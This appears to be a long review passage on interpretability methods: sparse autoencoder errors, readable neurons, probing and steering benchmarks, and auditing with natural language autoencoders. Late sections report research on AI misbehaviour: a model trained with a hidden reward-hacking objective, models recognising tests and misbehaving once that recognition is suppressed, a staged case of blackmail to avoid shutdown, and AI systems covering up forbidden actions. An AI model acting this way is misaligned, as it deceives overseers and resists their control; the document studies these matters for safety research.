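Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* tries to explain how a model arrives at an output, so it has to deal with errors at every layer. Its replacement model uses the latents of a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs and keeps the original attention layers, which move information between tokens. An error at an early layer changes the input to later layers, so errors can accumulate.

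The team's largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the team used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million latents.

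To study a particular prompt, the researchers take the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder missed and add it back as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns to those of the original model. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because of the error nodes. An error node can influence later latents, but the graph doesn't include its causes, so an effect can't be traced back past it.

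The team uses two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score counts each step whose inputs come from latents or the prompt. The replacement score counts only influence traceable all the way from the prompt to the output. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph for the same prompt with a separate transcoder at each layer had a similar completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

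The difference probably comes from the number of steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If latents explained 80% of the input at every step, they would explain about 60% of the influence over 2.3 steps ($0.8^{2.3}$) and 44% over 3.7. Long chains of reasoning should therefore be harder to trace than short ones, even when each step has the same error.

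Shorter paths can also mislead. On a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder left this sequence out. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism, even if its reconstruction error is small.

Error nodes sometimes prevent researchers from tracing a behavior to its cause. The researchers gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated the latents for refusal. They note that the prompt is very unlike typical text, so poor reconstruction is unsurprising. But an explanation would be especially valuable for unusual prompts like this one.

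In their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own rough estimate. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even those explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines what error nodes do when Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". Removing the error nodes for the residual stream did much more damage than removing those for the MLP and attention outputs. The researchers speculate that the residual stream errors contain intermediate steps in computing a plural-subject feature across several layers. They describe the work as preliminary, and not all of them fully accept this idea.

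### Missing information and missing concepts

A loss increase measures how much worse the model's predictions get on average, and very different maps can produce the same increase. The GPT-4 result therefore does not mean that the SAE found 10% of GPT-4's features.

Consider again the increase of 0.2 in the invented model. One dictionary might lack latents for two million concepts, each present on a different one in ten million tokens and each adding 1 to the loss on those tokens:

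$$2 \times 10^6 \times 10^{-7} \times 1 = 0.2$$

Another dictionary might have a latent for every concept but get the concepts' strengths slightly wrong, adding 0.2 to the loss on every token. The substitution test gives the same result for both dictionaries. Like explained variance, that result would barely change if a single rare concept were missing.

How the error changes as the dictionary grows is more informative than its total. If the unexplained part shrinks, some of it probably came from features that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it stays constant, the extra latents are not capturing it, and many or few concepts could be missing.

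Researchers can check whether the error contains a particular concept. On the French contract token, the legal latent is inactive, but a readout of the error along the legal direction gives 0.75, compared with a true strength of 1, so most of the legal signal is in the error. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent unless researchers have also checked the error on the same text.

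## The rival inventory: reading the model's own neurons

Researchers can always train a larger SAE dictionary, but a model's neurons are a fixed set. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, so researchers could finish describing them all. This inventory would also have no reconstruction error, because the neurons' values determine exactly what each MLP adds to the residual stream.

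Researchers turned away from neurons because so many single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026 several groups went back to them with newer models and better tools, and concluded that most neurons are readable.

### Latents that match no neuron

Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 that 82% of the latents they sampled had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, which is one reason to doubt that neurons could replace a dictionary. At a correlation of 0.3, a neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in a latent.

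This doesn't show that the neurons are unreadable, because the correlation also falls when a latent is narrower than a neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on a small share $q$ of tokens, and a latent is active on a share $p$, all of which also activate the neuron. If both are either on or off, their correlation is about $\sqrt{p/q}$, which is below 0.3 when the latent covers less than 9% of the neuron's tokens. A neuron for cars and a latent for one make of car could both be clear and still have a correlation below 0.3.

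### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

In the Llama and Qwen models that most of the new studies use, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input $x$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The vectors $g$ and $u$ are fixed weights. The first factor works as a gate, because SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If $g \cdot x = 3$ and $u \cdot x = -2$, the activation $a$ is −5.7. If $g \cdot x$ is −3 instead, the gate is almost closed and $a$ is 0.3.

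The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is an output vector that is the same for every input. Since $a$ can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the residual stream in either of two opposite directions. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles and often describe them separately.

### Circuits made of neurons

In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE latents by counting how many of each it takes to account for one behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb has to be "like" and not "likes", and measured how strongly the model preferred the right form. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. The score for the kept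 units, or circuit, is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where $m$ is the preference with only the circuit intact, with no unit intact, and in the full model. If these are 3.8, 0 and 4, the circuit is 95% faithful. The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged only the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared.

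About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, so neurons were about as sparse a basis as the SAE latents from Llama Scope. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Switching to the activations inside the MLP made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and better estimates of each unit's effect removed the remaining difference between neurons and SAEs.

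The result removes one practical argument for SAEs, especially since a circuit of neurons needs no error nodes. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, and the 200 neurons explain only part of it. The other neurons keep their average values, so they can still carry information common to the test sentences, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

A small circuit is not necessarily readable. Better evidence for readability comes from a second task, in which the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. For this task, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons.

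### How many jobs a neuron has

In October the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay based on months of looking at neurons in image and language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and criteria, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

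Cammarata says the 90% depends on where one sets the thresholds, and largely on how many weak activations to count. The neuron for Donald Trump, for example, is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected with him. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though from small samples. Imperfect tools can also make a neuron look mixed. One tool attributed several unrelated functions to a neuron for the Titanic because it analyzed only the preceding text and missed that the next word was often "boat".

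The other choice is what to count as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it first detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who has followed the neuron through training will see one job, but a person who sees only the trained neuron might reasonably count two. A rater given enough freedom could probably find a link between the things almost any neuron responds to. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence that few neurons are arbitrary than that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

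### Testing the descriptions

A description is harder to judge generously after the fact if it has to predict something. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports such tests for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote the descriptions, which another model then used in three ways.

- Given a passage, it predicted whether the neuron would be active, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
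- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and putting in the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could at best be repaired.
- It wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest, because a description such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from random text quite well even if the neuron responded only to Colorado. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists further controls that neuron readings usually lack, including text where the word for a concept appears in another role. Without that control, a neuron for the word "for" could be mistaken for a neuron for loops in computer code. The other two tests are more demanding, though both concern strong activations. The third is particularly impressive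 because its text didn't exist when the agents wrote the descriptions.

Tigges and colleagues also traced what drives each neuron and what later uses its output, then grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

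They concentrate on strong activations because the model seems to depend on little else. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts to zero, its loss rose by only 2.9%. But a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing a lot of training compute. For a model with a loss of 2.0, the rise would be 0.058, which is equivalent to losing about half the training compute on the invented loss curve used earlier for the substitution test. That is still far better than the result for GPT-4, where replacing the activations at just one layer with an SAE's reconstruction was equivalent to losing 90% of the compute.

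### How many neurons a token needs

The sparsity figure comes from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and excludes part of it. Besides the experts selected for each token, the model has a shared expert that is always on, which the researchers left untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculated that counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together would lower that share to 12% for the same loss.

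The same study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
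| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons is 21.5% of the total, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token at the single layer they covered. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and an SAE loses more information, but it shows how many more units the complete inventory requires. Even if each neuron has a short description, a full account of one token would need hundreds of thousands of these descriptions.

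inneratom-ai also suspects that some of the cleanness in mixture-of-experts models comes from the router, which sends each expert a particular kind of token. A neuron that only ever receives chemistry text will look like a chemistry neuron. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and there the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

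### Reading a neuron's output with the J-lens

All the descriptions so far start from the text that activates a neuron. Another approach is to translate the output vector that the neuron adds into words. Researchers used to do this by comparing that vector directly with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), only the last layers need to align with those token vectors, and earlier layers may store a concept along any direction that works for the next computation.

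The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, one nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and records how the final layer moves in response. The average response over many positions and prompts is a matrix $J_\ell$. The score of token $v$ for an output vector $w$ is then

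$$e_v \cdot (J_\ell\, w), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $e_v$ is the token's own vector.

In an invented two-dimensional model, the token "Paris" has the vector $(1, 0)$ and "John" has $(0, 1)$. A neuron in an early layer adds $w = (1,\ 0.2)$. Comparing $w$ directly with the token vectors gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0.2, so the neuron appears to promote "Paris". But if the later layers swap the two coordinates, $J_\ell\, w$ is $(0.2,\ 1)$, and the neuron promotes "John".

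The lens gives an average effect, so it can be wrong about a particular prompt. Anthropic reported in October that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. Both versions express everything as a list of tokens, which suits a neuron for "John" much better than one that tracks nested brackets.

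Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to re-examine three objections to neurons. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, which counters the objection that neurons mix unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has a single function, promoting "John", which the usual automated description failed to mention.

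This makes it simpler to trace how the model arrives at a word, but it helps much less with detection. Someone who sees that the "John" neuron is active still cannot tell whether the text is about passwords or the Bible, so the 1% figure does not replace a measurement of specificity.

A second objection is that representations change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. A third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that many neurons usually have to be changed before the model gets a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they try using neurons for safety work.

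### The dispute over superposition

In his essay, Cammarata also argues that the main evidence for superposition was misread. He re-examines Inception v1, the image classifier whose neuron for cat faces and car fronts became the standard example. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. A related circuit had seemed to store a car feature in unrelated dog neurons, but he found nothing later in the network that uses this combination of neurons.

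His experiments with retrained networks are stronger evidence. The last layer of Inception v1 had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron, but his smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars.

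Some researchers accept much of this for neurons without giving up superposition, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats as a separate claim from polysemanticity. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

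The relative sizes of the neuron space and the residual stream support her last point. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If most neurons stand for distinct concepts, the residual stream must hold more concepts than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis says. Clean neurons would then support superposition in the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs.

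The residual stream also has no ready-made units to use instead. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found similar patterns along individual coordinates of the residual stream in independently trained models, but these are not a full set of natural axes.

There is also direct evidence against neurons, though from an older kind of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata attributes similar problems in Inception v1 to its architecture, which could also be the cause in AlexNet. Studying either network can't settle the question for language models.

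### From readable neurons to an explained model

Other critics doubt that readable neurons would change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises their reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but says it does not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That figure is as hard to check as the 90%, because there is no agreed unit for measuring understanding. Cammarata replies that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

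The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether a person can read each neuron, and the tests by Tigges and colleagues were fairly encouraging for strong activations. The other is whether descriptions of all the neurons would explain the model. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s, but Henry (2026) notes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that people still argue about what it does and why.

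A finished list of neurons would leave out attention, which has no neurons, and every concept that the model represents only through several neurons together. Llama's 458,752 neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous, so an inventory of combinations, like a learned dictionary, has no natural end.

If Claude identifies London boroughs by combining neurons for broader properties, even a complete list of its neurons would have no entries for those boroughs. The list could therefore score lower on the 2024 coverage test than the SAE that found 60% of the boroughs. Running that test on neurons would show how much of a model's knowledge is represented by individual neurons.

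## Tests in use: finding, detecting and auditing with partial maps

A feature map with gaps may still be good enough for a particular job. To find out, researchers take a task with a known answer, do it with the map, and compare the result with that of the simplest method that needs no map. Since early 2025 they have tested three jobs this way: detecting a concept they can already name, steering a model, and discovering something about a model that nobody had thought to look for. SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods at detection and steering. They have done better at discovery, although simpler methods have since matched them in some of the best-known cases.

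### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in a user's request. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they trained classifiers on requests that used some jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), then tested them on requests with new ones. They compared a linear probe, which reads the whole activation, with a sparse probe, which reads only a few SAE latents. They expected the sparse probe to work better on new jailbreaks, because a classifier built from a few readable concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

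The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent separated the training examples well. A probe on about 20 latents did, but it was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one on the original activations, so some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error.

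### A test on 113 tasks

SAEs might do better on concepts other than harmful intent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on those. They compared it with the same type of classifier trained on the full activation, and with four other standard methods. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

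With so many SAEs to choose from, one would often win by luck. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to existing tools would help. For each task, they chose the method that did best on a validation set, then scored it on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

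They then tried conditions in which a few readable concepts should help most. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training ones, such as being in another language, the probes often did worse than the ordinary classifier.

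An Anthropic study from 2024 found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. The Anthropic study took each latent's highest value over all the tokens in a passage, and did the same for each coordinate of the activations. The resulting activation vector may not resemble the activation at any of the tokens. A better baseline learns how much weight to give each token.

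| What the probes could read | Share of tasks that SAE probes won |
|---|---|
| Both: last token only | 2.2% |
| SAE probes: all tokens; baselines: last token only | 19.6% |
| Both: last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins in 46 tasks, so they probably come from a handful of cases. They still show how much an SAE's apparent advantage depends on the effort put into the alternative.

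Dictionary size made little difference to the probes, although the SAEs ranged from about 16,000 latents to a million. Most of the tasks concern fairly common concepts, so the rarer concepts that a larger dictionary adds may not matter here. The number of active latents (L0) mattered more, and SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes.

One failure was easy to trace. In a task to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Unlike the Golden Gate Bridge latent, this one did not work across languages, and you couldn't tell this from its description ("mentions of living rooms"). Someone who used it to search French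 text for living rooms would find nothing, even if the text mentioned them.

### Whether detection is a fair test

Samuel Marks of Anthropic disputed what the DeepMind result shows about SAEs. In an exchange with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, he argued that even a perfect decomposition into readable concepts might not produce better sparse probes. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether an SAE has found the right ones. A latent's value is also computed from the activation, so latents can't contain information that the activation lacks. Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this objection, and say that even a model's true representations might give only a mild advantage in probing.

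Nanda replied that slightly worse SAE probes would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implies the SAE failed to find the right concept, unless the model has no concept of harmful intent. The test on reconstructions supports Nanda. It used a linear probe on both the original activations and the reconstructions, so the restriction to a few latents can't explain the drop in performance. A perfect decomposition would have caused no drop in that test, so at least part of the shortfall comes from the SAE.

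### Steering against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B include a given concept in their answers. A language model scored each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE latents were not competitive at steering or, in a separate test, at detecting concepts.

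The benchmark took its concepts from automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and steered with the latent each description belonged to. A latent with a misleading description would therefore lower the SAE's score. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that steering scores improved two- to threefold when they kept only latents with a suitable effect on the output.

In May 2026, for example, Anthropic researchers found two latents in a cross-layer transcoder that looked almost the same on the prompt "What is the color of grass?". Both were active on the word "green", in similar text, and both directly promoted green-related tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing. The other latent fed into later latents for colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second latent changed the answer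 from the code for green to the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group. Only one latent per group could change the answer to a given prompt. On their scale, a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average rank of the correct latent |
|---|---|
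| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later latents it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did barely better than chance when given only the passages, which are the usual basis for describing a latent. The researchers chose a small number of hard groups, so the scores don't apply to latents in general. But a feature map entry that describes only the text that activates a latent can leave out what the latent does.

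Earlier results on steering are mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one study in which switching off latents was better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. They cite another in which SAEs were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons.

### Better scores and better tools

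*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity are also more useful. It scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including how well they separate related concepts and whether they help remove knowledge from a model. SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and their lead grew with dictionary size.

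Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs from this suite to test eight designs dating from October 2023 to December 2024 on their probing tasks. Newer designs did slightly better, but the differences were small compared with the spread between SAEs, and the trend was not statistically significant. More than a year of improvements in reconstruction had led to little or no improvement in detection.

### Discovering what nobody labelled

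Every detection test starts with a concept that someone has already named and labelled. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue that this explains the pattern of results. Researchers with labelled examples can train a probe directly, but only for a concept they have already thought of. An SAE produces candidate concepts without labels, so a person can look through them for unexpected ones.

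Kantamneni and colleagues had two such surprises. One task used a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to bad grammar often disagreed with the labels, and when the researchers read the sentences, they found that the latent was often right. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. In another task, telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one of the most useful latents responded mainly to full stops. It worked because the ChatGPT passages more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could score well on this collection without learning anything about style.

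The team later got the same insights from an ordinary classifier. It flagged similar mislabelled sentences, and when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes a recurring pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. But the SAE made both discoveries first, and the classifier needs a labelled task to start from. SAEs weren't necessary for these discoveries, but the examples show that a partial map can lead people to real problems.

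Marks thinks SAEs are also useful when people know what they are looking for but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to build a dataset that distinguishes a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks the user believes. Marks and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed most of this bias by switching off gender-related latents, without using gender labels. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than it looked, but thinks the argument still holds for concepts that aren't tied to particular words.

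### The auditing game

In an audit, investigators look for problems in a model without knowing in advance what they are. Researchers can turn this into a test with a known answer by planting the problem themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that reward models give recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, so it added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective.

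Three teams found it. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and between them they used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. SAEs clearly helped, because researchers could look for suspicious latents and read the training passages that activated them. But the game doesn't show that SAEs were needed. As Marks points out, searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, also worked well. That search was a more direct way into the training data than finding passages through latents.

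The training data contained documents that described the planted behaviour, which limits how far the result applies. If a harmful tendency came from a few obscure documents, or from no particular ones, neither method would have such descriptions to rely on.

### Replacing latents with sentences

In 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool without a fixed dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds activations as an SAE does, but the stage in the middle is a written explanation instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one in three steps:

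1. They make two copies of the language model they want to study.
2. One copy receives an activation and writes an explanation of it. The other receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. They train both copies together with reinforcement learning, which rewards accurate reconstructions.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of NLAs in the auditing game, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had the hidden motivation. This time the auditor was an AI agent without access to the training data that had implanted the motivation. The researchers had trained both the NLAs and the SAEs only on general data. The agent found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. It therefore succeeded at least four times as often with NLAs, but still failed in about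 six out of seven attempts.

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The explanations mentioned such a suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions in coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1%, so the explanations don't mention testing everywhere. But nobody has an independent count of how often the model suspected a test, so the difference between the tests and ordinary conversations is better evidence than the exact percentages.

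The main risk is that the explanations can be false. For example, one NLA explanation included the false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Readers can catch that kind of mistake by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way. Such errors are understandable because training rewards explanations that help to rebuild the activation, even if some of their statements are false. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. Explaining each activation also takes hundreds of tokens, so Anthropic considers NLAs impractical for reading every token of a long transcript.

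An NLA has no dictionary size, but its explanations have limited length, so they could still leave out rare or faint concepts, much as an SAE does.

Auditors can also read the model's own neurons, which avoids invented text and doesn't require a learned dictionary. But Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions are less precise for weak activations, and a concept spread over many neurons may not activate any of them strongly.

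Whatever units auditors use, they still have to work out which ones matter. In the same work that compared the two "green" latents, Anthropic's researchers examined several latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a staged scenario in which the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one latent made the model resort to blackmail. None of the others had that effect, although some had similar descriptions. The others fed into later latents connected with talking about desperation rather than acting on it, which may explain why. An auditor who had tested only one of the others might have concluded that desperation played no part.

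### Two teams change course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being, partly because of the detection results. Nanda later also cited several failures on practical tasks, known defects such as absorption and missing features, and successes that were either contrived or limited to discovery. Nanda argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

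The team described a broader change in December 2025, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up complete reverse-engineering as their goal in favour of problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. They now measure progress on tasks with objective results. They think they would have learned much more in 2024 if they had judged SAEs that way instead of by reconstruction and sparsity, because nobody could say what a lower but still imperfect error meant. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and developing new ones only after those fail.

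Their main example shows how useful partial understanding can be. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a single direction associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The researchers did not need a map of the model's other features to do this.

The team says that ambitious reverse-engineering might still work and need not stop. It also released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of SAEs, in the same month. In the comments on the post, one critic objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. A complete feature map might likewise have benefits that practical tests would miss until it was nearly finished.

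Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that it had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes models at other levels of detail. Lindsey gives two pressing reasons:

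- Reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such incidents, investigators need to know what led the model to act as it did.

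These reasons are about urgency, and a team could accept them and still believe that complete maps are possible. Anthropic was still publishing work on dictionaries in 2026, including the study of the "green" latents in May and a new kind of SAE from its fellows programme in June. DeepMind's reasons include evidence against SAEs, but mainly against using them for known concepts, so neither change of course tests whether feature maps can be completed.

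### When a search finds nothing

Incident investigations and pre-release audits both use a map to search for a cause or a problem. Gaps in the map matter much more when the search finds nothing than when it finds something. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. The researchers could then examine that data directly, so it no longer mattered how much the NLAs had missed elsewhere.

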